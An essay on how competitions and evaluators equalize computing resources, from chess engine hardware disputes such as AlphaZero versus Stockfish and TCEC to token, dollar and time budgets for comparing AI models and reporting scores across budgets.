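A contest in microRTS, a small research game in the style of StarCraft, gives both programs in a match the same hardware. Under its *General Rules*, they run on the same computer, with 100 milliseconds each per game cycle. Because they share a computer, a program that keeps working in the background takes processor time from its opponent. The rules disqualify any program that does this to a noticeable extent, and any that consistently overruns its 100 milliseconds.

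The Annual Computer Poker Competition rented its machines. Waugh (2016), in *ACPC 2017*, warned entrants that the Amazon cloud computers for the next contest were "quite a bit less powerful than many desktop machines". Each team could submit up to 250 gigabytes and had at least a week to try its program on a full-sized competition machine. Sample output from the dealer software, in the competition's *acpc server*, lists limits of 10,000 for a response (ten seconds, if the unit is milliseconds), 600,000 for a hand (ten minutes) and 6,000 for the average hand (six seconds). The University of Alberta's *Poker Chips versus Silicon Chips* describes an earlier contest that tried two speeds, about a second per decision in one event and a much slower pace in another.

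Identical machines also fail to equalize the computation done before a contest, which matters in poker because a program can do most of its calculation in advance and look up the answers during play. In IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, a member of a team competing against the program Slumbot says his group prepared its programs on Canadian research supercomputers. Slumbot's creator used only low-end machines and, short of memory, kept the data on disk and let the calculation run for four months. The contest machines did nothing to even out that preparation, though the 250-gigabyte limit helped a little by capping how many precomputed answers a team could bring. Similarly, giving two language models the same token budget does not equalize the computation used to train them.

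The most explicit argument for fixing the machine comes from the Arimaa Challenge. Omar Syed, who invented the board game Arimaa, offered $10,000 for a program that could beat a chosen human player before 2020. He wanted progress in software and thought hardware was almost guaranteed to improve anyway, so the organisers would choose the computer each year, typically a standard machine costing no more than $1,000. Entrants couldn't break the hardware rule in the match because the ICGA ran the programs, but they could break other rules. Qualifying games didn't count if a programmer had set the program not to use its full time, and anyone who submitted a program that stopped working after a while had to return the prize and was barred from later years.

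The price limit only partly did what Syed wanted. It kept supercomputers out, but when David Wu's program Sharp won the challenge in 2015 (Syed, 2015), $1,000 bought a much faster computer than it had in 2004. A fixed reference machine such as CCRL's would also have prevented entrants from benefiting from ordinary hardware progress, though after ten years the organisers might have had trouble finding one that worked.

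### Fixed machines and fixed budgets for AI models

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, works much like the poker competition. Entrants send in code, and Kaggle runs it on hidden problems, using its own machines with no internet connection. Code that runs out of time gets no score. The ARC Prize, a contest in which programs must work out the rules behind visual puzzles, allowed 12 hours in 2025 on a machine with four Nvidia L4 graphics processors. The second AI Mathematical Olympiad contest, which ended the same year, used the same kind of machine and allowed five hours for 50 problems, or six minutes each. A team from Nvidia won by solving 34 of them. It used a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, and worked hard to make it run faster. Supporters of the chess limit had hoped that programmers would work on efficiency in this way once they could no longer add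 machines.

The winner of the first contest, in 2024, had solved 29 problems out of 50. The change from 29 to 34 doesn't reliably measure a year's progress, because the problems, the hours allowed and the graphics processors all changed too. To compare the two winners, the SSDF would have run the old one on the new machine.

Kaggle's method works for models that entrants can copy onto its machines, but the leading commercial models run only on their developers' servers, so these contests leave them out. Testers who want to include them have to equalise something other than hardware. They usually run every model in the same scaffold with the same token cap, as AISI did in the main experiment of its study of inference compute. Similarly, on one leaderboard for the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench, every model works in the same very simple scaffold and stops after 250 steps or three dollars'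 worth of tokens on a task. As with cores, the unit matters, because a cap in dollars gives a cheap model more tokens than an expensive one. Any fixed cap may also understate the ability of a model that was still making progress when it stopped.

A fixed machine works particularly well for comparing training methods. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which Keller Jordan started in 2024, contestants train a small language model to a set standard (a loss of 3.28 on web text it hasn't seen) as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors. They may change the model and the training method but not the data. The baseline took 45 minutes. By March 2026 the record was 85.56 seconds, according to METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents. That is about 32 times as fast on the same type of machine, so none of the gain came from better chips.

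Even so, two sets of eight H100s can run at slightly different speeds. When METR repeated the record run, it was slightly slower, which METR attributes to noise and hardware differences. The noise matters more now that AI agents compete, because an agent can try many changes and keep whichever looks best. When METR had several models try to improve the record, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the final versions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

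Timing noise can easily look like a real improvement. Suppose an agent tries 20 changes that have no effect, and single timings typically vary by half a percent. The best of the 20 will look about 0.9% faster. METR estimates that a real improvement of 1% costs roughly $2,500 in human labour, so the agent would seem to have done valuable work. Averaging 16 runs of each change would shrink the false gain to about a quarter of its size. A fixed machine makes this check possible, but the extra runs still cost money.

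### A machine that suits one design

At the 2023 software championship in Valencia, the organisers supplied computers with an eight-core AMD Ryzen 3700X and an Nvidia GT 710 graphics card. The processor was respectable, but the GT 710 is a very basic card, with 192 processing cores. Stoofvlees, an engine by Gian-Carlo Pascutto that depends on its graphics processor, used four RTX 4090 cards, each with 16,384 cores, in the open championship the same week.

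*The future of computer chess tournaments* says that a weak graphics card put Stoofvlees at a disadvantage. Stoofvlees lost one game to Fritz, then lost the return game after its operator took a risk. Every other game in the event was a draw, so these two wins made Fritz world software champion.

The organisers had kept to the rule. The 2010 text required the same cores, speed and memory on both sides, but did not mention graphics cards, which the leading engines of the time did not use. Stoofvlees and Fritz had identical machines with the same poor graphics cards. *H* was large for Fritz and much smaller for Stoofvlees, so it didn't cancel.

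It is less clear how serious the handicap was. Two games are very few, and the second was a gamble. Leela, which is also designed for graphics processors, had played in the 2022 software championship on an AMD 4750U laptop processor. Lc0's *WCCC* (2025), a page by Leela's developers, reports that Leela scored 6.5 out of 10 and came third, half a point short of a tie for first. That is close to its result in that year's open championship, so losing its eight A100s seems to have hurt Leela very little. But with so many draws, the results could easily have hidden a large difference in strength.

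Supporters of identical machines can reply that a known bias is easier to correct than an unknown one. The specification of the Valencia computers shows which engine they hurt, and *The future of computer chess tournaments* leaves the games played on them out of its conclusions. Anyone with the same model of computer could also measure the handicap by playing Stoofvlees with the GT 710 against Stoofvlees with a faster graphics card. In the open championship, four entrants used four different machines, so each of the six pairings had its own hardware gap. Jonny ran on a cluster of 3,200 cores and drew every game. The report attributes this to Jonny's opening book, which contained only main lines, but a reader can't tell from the results how much the cluster helped.

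The reply is right about the direction of the bias but too optimistic about its size. Nobody seems to have played the match between the two copies of Stoofvlees, so readers know only that Fritz's title should be discounted, but not by how much. The machines in the open championship were also known, but the uniform event's results are easier to correct because there is only one machine to study.

Organisers can also offer a choice of standard machines. From 2017 the AIIDE StarCraft contest could give a graphics processor to any program that needed one, although none used it that year. The SSDF tests Leela on an RTX 3060 Ti card and lists it with the engines on the Ryzen. *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023) shows Leela four points ahead of Stockfish 16, with error margins of about 30 and 50. The RTX 3060 Ti suits Leela better than a GT 710 does, but organisers must again decide which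 graphics card is a fair match for which processor, as they must in the Top Chess Engine Championship.

A shared scaffold can handicap a language model in the same way. Developers train their models with particular tools for editing files and running commands, and a model may work less well with tools it wasn't trained with. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed only about half as many software repairs in a simple scaffold as in the best public one. There is no reason to think the simple scaffold would lower every model's score equally. The evaluator can correct for this by running each model a second time in the scaffold its developer recommends, with the same token budget, and publishing both scores.

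## The case for converting different machines to a common measure

CCRL can adjust time limits between two computers because the same copy of Crafty or Stockfish runs on both. The method fails when two engines need different kinds of hardware. Stockfish can't use a graphics card, and Leela runs far more slowly without one, so a speed test with either engine would give an absurd value for the other's machine.

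Leela Chess Zero's early results in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online contest, show how much can depend on hardware. In season 12, in 2018, Leela had to play in the bottom division on the championship's ordinary processors. According to its developers, it drew 2 games and lost 25, and its only win was by forfeit. For season 13 the organisers provided a server with two GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards, and Leela won the same division with 22 points out of 28. Leela's program and network had also changed between the seasons, so the cards don't account for all of the improvement.

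Supporters of conversion conclude that identical machines favor some of these designs over others, and the weak graphics card in Valencia is evidence for this. They would let each engine run on hardware that suits it and keep the two machines in proportion with an exchange rate based on speed, price, electrical power or time. However, each of these measures gives a different rate.

### The AlphaZero matches

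The matches between AlphaZero and Stockfish started the longest argument about conversion rates between different machines. DeepMind held both matches and chose the hardware and settings for each side.

| Condition | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Stockfish's hash | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 CPU cores |
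| Thinking time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game plus 15 seconds a move |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |

AlphaZero used four TPUs in its match against Stockfish, which ran on a large server. Some early critics misunderstood this. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura told Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, that AlphaZero was basically using Google's supercomputer while Stockfish ran on the equivalent of his laptop. Silver and colleagues had used 5,000 TPUs, but only to generate AlphaZero's practice games. Google didn't sell TPUs, so an outsider had no easy way to judge how four of them compared with Stockfish's server.

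Tord Romstad, the Stockfish developer who had objected to the small hash and the fixed minute per move, also objected that DeepMind had used a year-old version of Stockfish with far more search threads than anyone had properly tested. He called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans" and expected many more draws under normal conditions, though he did not say that Stockfish would have won.

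A contributor to the forum thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong* supported the complaint about memory by calculating how quickly Stockfish would fill its hash table. Each stored position takes about 10 bytes, so at 70 million positions per second Stockfish could write 700 megabytes every second. It would fill one gigabyte in about a second and a half and overwrite it some forty times during a one-minute move. He thought 32 or 64 gigabytes would have been right. H.G. Muller reasonably asked whether anyone had measured the benefit of a larger hash, since the calculation shows that the table was overloaded but not how many rating points Stockfish lost as a result.

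Stockfish's lack of an opening book bothered Nakamura more than the processors did. Klein reports in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* that Nakamura called the match "dishonest", though he thought a book would have reduced AlphaZero's margin without changing the winner. Larry Kaufman, who worked on the rival engine Komodo, pointed out that AlphaZero had in effect built its own book during training, so it would have been fairer to give Stockfish one.

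DeepMind dealt with most of these complaints by playing more games. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018) describes the main match and several extra ones. AlphaZero also beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018, and it won from common human openings and from the openings of an earlier TCEC final. It beat a version of Stockfish with a strong opening book too, although the book helped Stockfish, which now won a substantial number of games when AlphaZero had Black (Pete, 2018, *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*).

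The halving of AlphaZero's lead between the two main matches, to about 52 Elo, is what one would expect if Stockfish's defenders were right about the margin, though longer games between engines also tend to produce more draws. (Even specialists had trouble keeping the conditions straight. ChessBase's *Full AlphaZero paper is published* (2018) gave the hash in the first match as 32 megabytes, and put AlphaZero's lead in the second at 104 Elo.)

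Playing more games on the same machines could not settle the complaint about hardware. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) wrote in *AlphaZero*, a summary for DeepMind's website, that each program had run on the hardware it was designed for. They added that one of AlphaZero's TPUs ran a trained network about as fast as an Nvidia Titan V graphics card, but warned that the two designs are not directly comparable.

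That comparison allows a rough price estimate. ChessBase estimated that the Titan V performed almost identically to the RTX 2080 Ti, which cost $1,200, so four would cost $4,800. Stockfish's two 22-core Xeon processors had a list price of roughly $4,100 each, or $8,200 for the pair. The four cards would cost less than Stockfish's processors, but AlphaZero's machine also had 44 CPU cores. If those cost the same as Stockfish's, AlphaZero's chips come to $13,000, about 1.6 times as much as Stockfish's. Using the Titan V's actual price of $3,000 raises the ratio to about 2.5.

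### What the time odds show

The most useful games in the *Science* paper are those in which Stockfish had its full three hours and AlphaZero had less. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of the time (18 minutes plus 1.5 seconds per move), when it examined about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did. Pete reports that Stockfish began to outscore AlphaZero only when the time odds reached 30 to 1.

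Readers who distrust DeepMind's choice of hardware can use these results to apply a different conversion rate between the machines. Giving an engine a tenth of the time is close to giving it the full time on a machine a tenth as fast. Anyone who thinks AlphaZero's hardware gave it a 2.5-fold advantage can therefore look at the match in which it had a tenth of the time, which it also won. No conversion rate based on those prices comes close to reversing the result.

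Equalizing the hardware by raw arithmetic might reverse the result of AlphaZero's match against Stockfish. Google rated its first TPU at 92 trillion simple operations per second. By a rough count, AlphaZero's four TPUs could do between thirty and a hundred times as much arithmetic as Stockfish's 44 Xeon cores, depending on the number format. To equalize the arithmetic, AlphaZero would have had to play with a thirtieth of Stockfish's thinking time or less, and Stockfish would have been ahead. This seems a poor definition of fairness, because Stockfish can't use the kind of arithmetic that a TPU does quickly, but it shows that the choice of unit can decide the winner.

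The time limit also makes conversion harder. In the 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues measured how each engine's rating rose as they lengthened its thinking time from 40 milliseconds a move, and AlphaZero gained more than Stockfish. If that result holds, AlphaZero benefits more from the same pair of machines in a slow game than in a fast one, so an exchange rate that is right for one time limit will be wrong for another.

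### The Leela ratio

When volunteers built Leela on AlphaZero's design, its supporters began to post match results from all sorts of home computers. Dietrich Kappe, an engine programmer, was tired of "breathless" reports in which Leela, on a good graphics card, destroyed a Stockfish that had one CPU. He proposed a formula to compare the conditions with those of DeepMind's first match:

Leela ratio = (Leela's nodes per second × 875) / Stockfish's nodes per second

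The 875 comes from the speeds in the 2017 preprint, 70 million positions per second for Stockfish divided by 80 thousand for AlphaZero. Suppose Leela examines 40,000 nodes per second on a graphics card and Stockfish examines 50 million on a processor. The ratio is then 40,000 × 875 / 50 million, or 0.7, which means that Leela's speed relative to Stockfish is 70% of what AlphaZero's was. Leela would need about 57,000 nodes per second for a ratio of 1.

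A ratio of 1 therefore means that the two machines are in the same proportion as in a match that Stockfish's supporters thought unfair and that AlphaZro won by 100 Elo, not that they are equal. The constant is also inexact. The speeds in the *Science* paper are 60 thousand and 60 million, which would make it 1,000 and turn the 0.7 into 0.8. According to ChessBase, these later speeds are averages over whole games, whereas the earlier ones came from the starting position alone.

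One Leela node takes far more work than one Stockfish node, so the two engines' speeds in nodes per second aren't directly comparable. Even Stockfish's own speed can double without doubling the useful work, because extra threads waste some of their nodes.

The ratio also changes when programmers improve an engine, even if the hardware stays the same. If Leela's developers switch to a better network that runs at a quarter of the speed, the ratio drops from 0.7 to 0.175. An organiser who wanted to restore the old ratio would have to give Leela four times as many graphics cards, even though it had become stronger. Stockfish 12's neural network cut its speed by about 40%, which by itself would raise a ratio of 0.7 to 1.14.

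Users argued over the formula in *Usefulness of "Leela ratio"*, a thread started by corres (2019). Kai Laskos thought it useful but warned that the ratio on one graphics card is smaller in one-minute games than in one-hour games and also depends on the cache size. Another member treated a ratio between 0.7 and 1.3 as acceptable. Andrew Grant, who wrote the engine Ethereal, called the formula "useful for naive comparison" of test conditions but useless for deciding what is balanced.

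Kappe agreed with Grant. He called his own formula naive and outdated, regretted its name, and said he looked forward to a successor so he could stop defending it. He still thought, rightly, that people needed some way to compare GPU and CPU performance. A reader who sees a Leela ratio of 5 beside a match result knows to discount the result, much as a reader of the SSDF list can see that one program had a newer PC. An organiser can use the ratio to spot a gross mismatch, but not to show that two machines are fairly matched.

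### TCEC's changing rules

The organisers of TCEC couldn't leave the matter open, because they had to decide what hardware to buy or accept from donors. In Chessdom's *TCEC S17*, their announcement for the season that began in January 2020, they said they were committed to "similar conditions to all playing engines". They called the balance between different systems an ongoing issue and said they looked for the fairest solution their budget allowed, but they gave no formula. Their stated main goal was to give programmers stronger and stronger hardware. The two aims can easily conflict, because a donor who improves only one kind of machine serves the main goal but upsets the balance.

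For season 17, a donor provided a CPU server with 88 cores, twice as many as before, and the GPU server moved to four RTX 2080 Ti cards. The organisers also planned separate leagues for CPU and GPU engines. *The 17th Top Chess Engine Championship* (Haworth and Hernandez, 2020) reports that the GPU league never took place. Only two neural-network engines were outside the top division, and both went straight to a play-off. Separate leagues would only have postponed comparing the two kinds of engine, since the best of each had to meet in the play-off, the top division and the final.

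Haworth and Hernandez put the increase in GPU power at 2.38 times, "not quite the factor of four on the CPU side". The factor of four comes from counting threads, which rose from 43 to 176, while physical cores only doubled, from 44 to 88. The upgrade therefore favoured the CPU engines if measured by threads, but slightly favoured the GPU engines if measured by cores. The ICGA had the same difficulty in 2009 when it tried to define eight cores.

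Leela won that season's final against Stockfish by 52.5 to 47.5, but its 18 Elo lead was well within the margin of error. The table shows their later finals. The hardware and scores come from Leela's developers, and the CPU details come from Domagała in the forum thread *TCEC S24 hardware ?*.

| Seasons | Stockfish's cores | Leela's graphics cards | Leela's points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 88 | 4 RTX 2080 Ti | 52.5 |
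| 18 to 21 | 88 | 4 V100 | 46.5, 45.5, 47, 44 |
| 23 to 26 | 52, of a newer type | 2 A100 | 41.5, 48, 48, 43 |

In that thread a spectator, John Kominek, wrote that CPU and GPU engines had shared one machine since season 23, though his own list of machines and the one kept by Leela's developers suggest that this may have begun a season earlier. Stockfish used the machine's processors and left its two expensive graphics cards idle, while Leela depended on those cards, so the shared machine wasn't a uniform platform in practice. Giving both engines the same computer is a simple rule to state and check, but the organisers still had to choose how many cores to put next to how many cards, and that choice set an exchange rate between them.

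Leela averaged 45.8 points in the four finals before the change and 45.1 in the four after it. The balance may have hardly moved, or it may have shifted while changes in the engines, both of which improved a great deal over those years, cancelled the effect.

The championship returned to separate machines in 2025, when a new donor paid for both. The specifications in Chessdom's *Innovations in Top Chess Engine Championship Season 28* (2025) are enough to calculate how much each side gained.

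| Measure | Old | New | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU cores | 52 | 256 | 4.9 times |
| CPU speed-test score, estimated | 80,000 | 360,000 to 400,000 | 4.5 to 5 times |
| GPU memory | 80 GB | 256 GB | 3.2 times |
| GPU tensor cores (for neural networks) | 864 | 5,440 | 6.3 times |
| GPU power | 500 watts | 3,600 watts | 7.2 times |
| GPU general-purpose cores | 13,824 | 174,080 | 12.6 times |

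The two CPU measures agree well, but the GPU measures range from 3 to 13. Leela's hardware improved less than Stockfish's by memory, but more by every other measure. GPU core counts are especially unreliable, because a core in one generation of card doesn't do the same work as a core in another. It would be better to run the same version of Leela on the old and new cards and compare its speed, which is CCRL's method. That would show how much Leela's hardware had improved, but not how many CPU cores would be a fair match for it.

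### Equal power, equal price or equal scores

Forum members in the thread *about the term of equal hardware* (2019) had already tried most of the obvious units for comparing an earlier pair of TCEC machines. Leela then had an RTX 2080 Ti and an RTX 2080, and the CPU engines had two 22-core Xeons. One member added up the rated power and got 465 watts for the graphics cards and 290 for the processors, so Leela had a 60% advantage by that measure.

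Srdja Matovic suggested multiplying the number of transistors on each chip by its clock speed, but left the calculation to his readers. The graphics cards come to 52.0 and the processors to 51.8, in billions of transistors times gigahertz, so the two are almost equal. But he had used the processors' top speed of 3.6 GHz, which they can't normally hold with every core busy. At their base speed of 2.2 GHz, the processors come to only 31.7, which brings Leela's advantage back to about 64%. Matovic also objected to using watts as the measure, because the manufacturers used different production processes, which affect how much power a chip needs for the same work.

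Dann Corbit replied that people could measure in watts, dollars or arithmetic operations and would always be comparing unlike things. But he thought the organisers had done well, because Leela and Stockfish turned out to be very close in strength and the match was competitive.

An organiser may reasonably want a competitive match, but a competitive match doesn't show that the hardware was equal. Two contributors argued about this the next year in *How do you know if your cpu is equal to your gpu?*. Ovyron proposed slowing Stockfish or Leela down until each scored 50%, and calling the hardware equal at that point. jp answered that this was handicapping. Race officials can put weights on the faster horse until two horses finish together, but nobody would then say the horses were equally fast. By the same method, an organiser could find hardware on which an ancient version of Crafty scored 50%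 against Leela.

The simple formula for a rating lead, (P_A − P_B) + (H_A − H_B), shows that jp was right. Ovyron's method picks hardware that makes the sum zero. If engine A has the better program, the method gives it a machine just weak enough to cancel that advantage, which hides the difference the match was supposed to measure.

The time handicap that would have made the two sides even still measures how far ahead AlphaZero was on that hardware, and we can use it without agreeing on what equal hardware would be. In DeepMind's games with time odds, that handicap would have been somewhere between 10 to 1 and 30 to 1.

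### Tokens, dollars, hours and energy

An evaluator comparing commercial AI models, whose hardware only the developers control, can choose from much the same units: tokens, dollars, time and energy.

A token budget is easy to enforce and doesn't depend on anyone's price list. But like nodes per second, it doesn't account for how much computation each unit takes. As a rule of thumb, a model does about two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses. If one model uses 200 billion parameters for every token and another uses 10 billion, the first does about 20 times as much computation within the same token budget. Developers also divide text into tokens in different ways, so the same document may use up more of one model's budget than of another's.

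Tokens are also a poor guide to useful work. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares repeated runs by coding agents on the same problems. The most expensive run on a problem generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and runs of moderate cost succeeded most often. An agent that has misunderstood a bug may well keep reading files and trying repairs until its budget runs out. A high token count can therefore be a sign of trouble, and shouldn't be used to measure how much thinking went into the answer.

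Dollars take the size of the model into account, at least roughly, since developers usually charge more per token for larger models. But the bill also depends on how the scaffold handles text that the model has already read. Providers store recent input and charge less when the model reads it again. *The Harness Effect* (2026) puts the discounted price at roughly a tenth of the list price. If a fraction *h* of the input tokens are such repeats, and the provider charges them at a fraction *κ* of the list price, then

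average input price = list price × (1 − h + κh)

An agent might read ten million tokens on a task, mostly by rereading its own history. At an invented list price of $3 per million, that input costs $30 without a discount. If 95% of it qualifies for a 90% discount, it costs $4.35. Two evaluators could therefore run the same model on the same task, with the same number of tokens, and report input costs that differ by a factor of about seven. The difference matters most for agents because their input can outweigh their output by about 100 to 1.

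A price also depends on factors unrelated to computation. A developer may sell a new model at a loss to win customers, or at a large premium because it has no competitor. The equivalent in chess would be to set the exchange rate between machines by what a shop charges for a graphics card that week.

Users care about how long they wait, but a time limit does little to limit computation, as at the Mathematical Olympiad. Response time also depends on how busy the provider's servers are. The same model can take twice as long on a Monday morning as on a Sunday night, just as a chess program would run slower on a computer that other people were also using.

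Energy is a physical quantity, so no company can discount it, but somebody has to decide what to include. In August 2025 Google reported that a typical text request to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, counting the active AI chips, idle machines, ordinary processors and memory, and cooling. Counting only the active AI chips, the figure was 0.10. Both methods are legitimate, but an evaluator who compared one company's broad figure with another's narrow one would be out by a factor of more than two. Most developers don't publish the energy use of individual tasks, so for now an outside tester can measure it only for models that run on the tester's own machines. Even there, newer chips do more work per watt, so the comparison would favour whichever model ran on newer chips.

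Dollars seem the most useful unit for comparing commercial models, despite their faults. An outsider can observe prices, they apply to every kind of chip, and they are what the customer pays. Dollars work poorly for comparing versions of one model. Token counts are better for that, because a token takes nearly the same amount of computation in each version, but they work poorly for comparing different commercial models.

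### Scores and costs on the ARC Prize leaderboard

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the visual-puzzle contest, uses dollars as a common measure. Its public leaderboard plots each system's score against the cost per task, with cost on a logarithmic scale. The organisation argues that intelligence includes efficiency, so a system that reaches a score for less money has shown an aspect of intelligence that a more expensive one hasn't. Dollars also allow a comparison with people, and the leaderboard includes a human panel at $17 a task. It shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run on the whole test.

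Two leaderboard entries from November 2025 show why the extra axis helps. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version of the puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% at $0.81 a task, and Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45.1% at $77.16. Deep Think scored 14 points higher, but each task cost about 95 times as much, which a reader couldn't tell from the scores alone. Whether the higher score is worth the extra money depends on what the reader wants the answers for.

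Running time can greatly understate the difference in computation between two runs. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on the first version of its puzzles. The model scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. The larger run used 172 times as many tokens but took only about 11 times as long per puzzle (13.8 minutes compared with 1.3), presumably because many of the attempts ran in parallel.

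OpenAI was not yet selling o3, so ARC Prize had to estimate the cost of the larger run. Its first estimate was about $3,000 a task. In April 2025 it thought the figure might be nearer $30,000, because OpenAI had since set a very high price for o1-pro, which seemed a better guide. By December 2025 it was using $4,500. The estimates for this same run changed only because ARC Prize changed its assumption about the price.

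Uncertainty about what the o3 run cost affects any claim about progress since then. In December 2025 ARC Prize announced that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% on the same version of the puzzles at $11.64 a task, and described this as a 390-fold improvement in efficiency within a year. That figure assumes o3 cost $4,500 a task. If o3 cost $3,000, the improvement was about 260-fold, and if it cost $30,000, it was nearly 2,600-fold. The improvement is enormous in all three cases, but "390" is much more precise than the evidence allows.

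### How quickly dollar figures go out of date

Even an accurate price soon stops being useful for comparisons with newer systems. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in March 2025 that the price per token for a given level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level. Price per token can mislead if newer models use more tokens, so Epoch AI also checked the cost of running whole evaluations. The largest discrepancy, as quoted by the blog Simian Words, was for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The price per token fell 400-fold a year, while the cost of the evaluation fell 200-fold. This implies that the number of tokens models used to reach that score roughly doubled each year.

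The rate at which inference prices fall is hard to estimate precisely. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* tracks the price of the cheapest model that could reach each level of accuracy on coding tests. For one test, Aider Polyglot, it gives halving times of 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months from the same data, depending on the statistical method used to fit the line. These are equivalent to price falls of about 31-fold, 365-fold and 3,200-fold over a year. The data covered a short period, and small differences in halving time compound quickly.

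The cost of matching earlier performance has fallen more slowly for office work. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) repeats a 2024 test in which agents carry out 690 tasks such as sending emails. Qwen3.5 did better than GPT-4, the best model of 2024, at about a hundredth of the cost, which works out to a tenfold fall each year for two years. At that rate, a cost reported six months ago would be about three times too high for a buyer who wanted the same performance today.

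Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in the price of a given level of AI performance. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that Nvidia's GB300 gives about 37 times as much computing per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, an improvement of roughly 1.5 times a year over nine years. Most of the fall must therefore come from other things, such as smaller models that do the same work, more efficient software and competition between sellers.

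Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* predicts that, if these trends continue, any ability that AI has today will soon be very cheap. That helps people who are content with today's performance, but those who always want the best available result may not save anything, because developers can use cheaper tokens to sell longer reasoning and more attempts. A company's AI bill can therefore keep growing while AI gets cheaper. Similarly, the GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, even though each unit of computing on it costs far less.

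A cost figure stays useful for longer if the evaluator records the token counts behind it. Suppose a run used 500,000 new input tokens, 9.5 million discounted input tokens and 100,000 output tokens. Anyone can later multiply those counts by current prices to find what the same run would cost, which they couldn't do from "$5.85 per task" alone. The counts don't show whether a newer model could do the task with fewer tokens, so someone would have to run that model to find out. Neither the counts nor any exchange rate can show how either model would have done with a larger budget, which requires results at a range of budgets.

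## The case for reporting performance at many budgets

A reader who doesn't know the compute budgets behind two models' scores can't tell which model is better. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2026 that evaluators should routinely publish results at a range of budgets. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the abstract of a talk for ICML, a machine-learning conference, he wrote that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in what models can do, and proposed plotting performance against compute.

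In *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, an interview published by The Transcript Desk, Brown says one number per benchmark made sense for GPT-2 and GPT-3 but was already doubtful for GPT-4. By then people were getting better answers just by asking a model to reason step by step. He praises ARC Prize for putting cost on the horizontal axis.

Brown came to this view from poker. In his lecture slides *RL for LLMs* (2026), he recalls that the annual computer poker contest turned into a race to build larger models. In 2015 his team's program Claudico lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands. Its successor, Libratus, worked out more of its play during the hand and beat four professionals in 2017.

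### GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5

Brown's example in the slides is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026 as the successor to GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists one score per model on each test. A footnote gives the reasoning effort, "xhigh", only for OpenAI's own models. The first two rows of the table below come from that announcement. The others come from outside testers, whose results OpenAI included in the model's system card, a report on its safety tests.

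| Cybersecurity test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 79.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI's internal hacking puzzles | 83.7% | 88.1% |
| AISI's expert tasks, one attempt | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| AISI's expert tasks, five attempts | 71.4% | 90.5% |
| Irregular's long simulated attacks | 9% | 26% |

Irregular, a security company, found that GPT-5.5 improved more on long attacks than the modest gain in the first two rows suggests. The model succeeded almost three times as often, and the cost of each success fell by a factor of 2.7. The cost per success is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate, so each attempt must have cost about the same with both models (26/9 divided by 2.7 is 1.07). This estimate is rough because Irregular averaged the costs over different challenges, but it suggests that GPT-5.5 did better with the same money, which the success rates alone can't show.

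Some of the contrast between the rows comes from the tests' 100% ceiling. A model that already scores 79% can gain at most 21 points, however much better its successor is.

AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on its expert tasks, and performance was still rising at that limit, so its scores are lower bounds. GPT-5.5 led by 14 points with one attempt and by 19 with five. Each score has an error margin of 13 to 20 points, so the wider gap with five attempts could be due to chance.

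The number of attempts is also part of the budget, and it varies across OpenAI's own tests. For one set of hacking puzzles, OpenAI reports the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. For its simulated networks, one success in 16 trials counts as a pass. For a test of attacks on web applications, it reports the success rate of a single attempt. A model that succeeds one time in five would score 20% by the single-attempt rule and 93% by the 12-attempt rule.

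Even the ranking of two models can depend on which versions are compared. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, GPT-5.5 with tools beat GPT-5.4 by 52.2% to 52.1%, but GPT-5.4 Pro beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 58.7% to 57.2%. Both gaps are too small to prove much. OpenAI sells the Pro versions for harder questions, and charges six times as much per token for GPT-5.5 Pro as for GPT-5.5.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, provide better evidence of reversals. They ran four models on three reasoning benchmarks with seven output limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens, and the ranking of the models reversed on all three. Those limits are far below the millions of tokens that agents use, so the experiment can't show how often rankings reverse at large budgets.

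### When no plateau is in reach

A single score would be enough if testers could always run a model until it stopped improving. METR took this approach in its original study of time horizons, giving models enough tokens to reach a plateau. Brown objects that a strong model may keep improving past any budget the tester can afford. He notes in his slides that OpenAI's o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes and the model that won Olympiad gold for hours, and that scaffolds now keep models working for days or weeks. Testers can be sure of what a model can do in a month only by running it that long.

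AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that performance in the institute's simulated company networks would probably still improve beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

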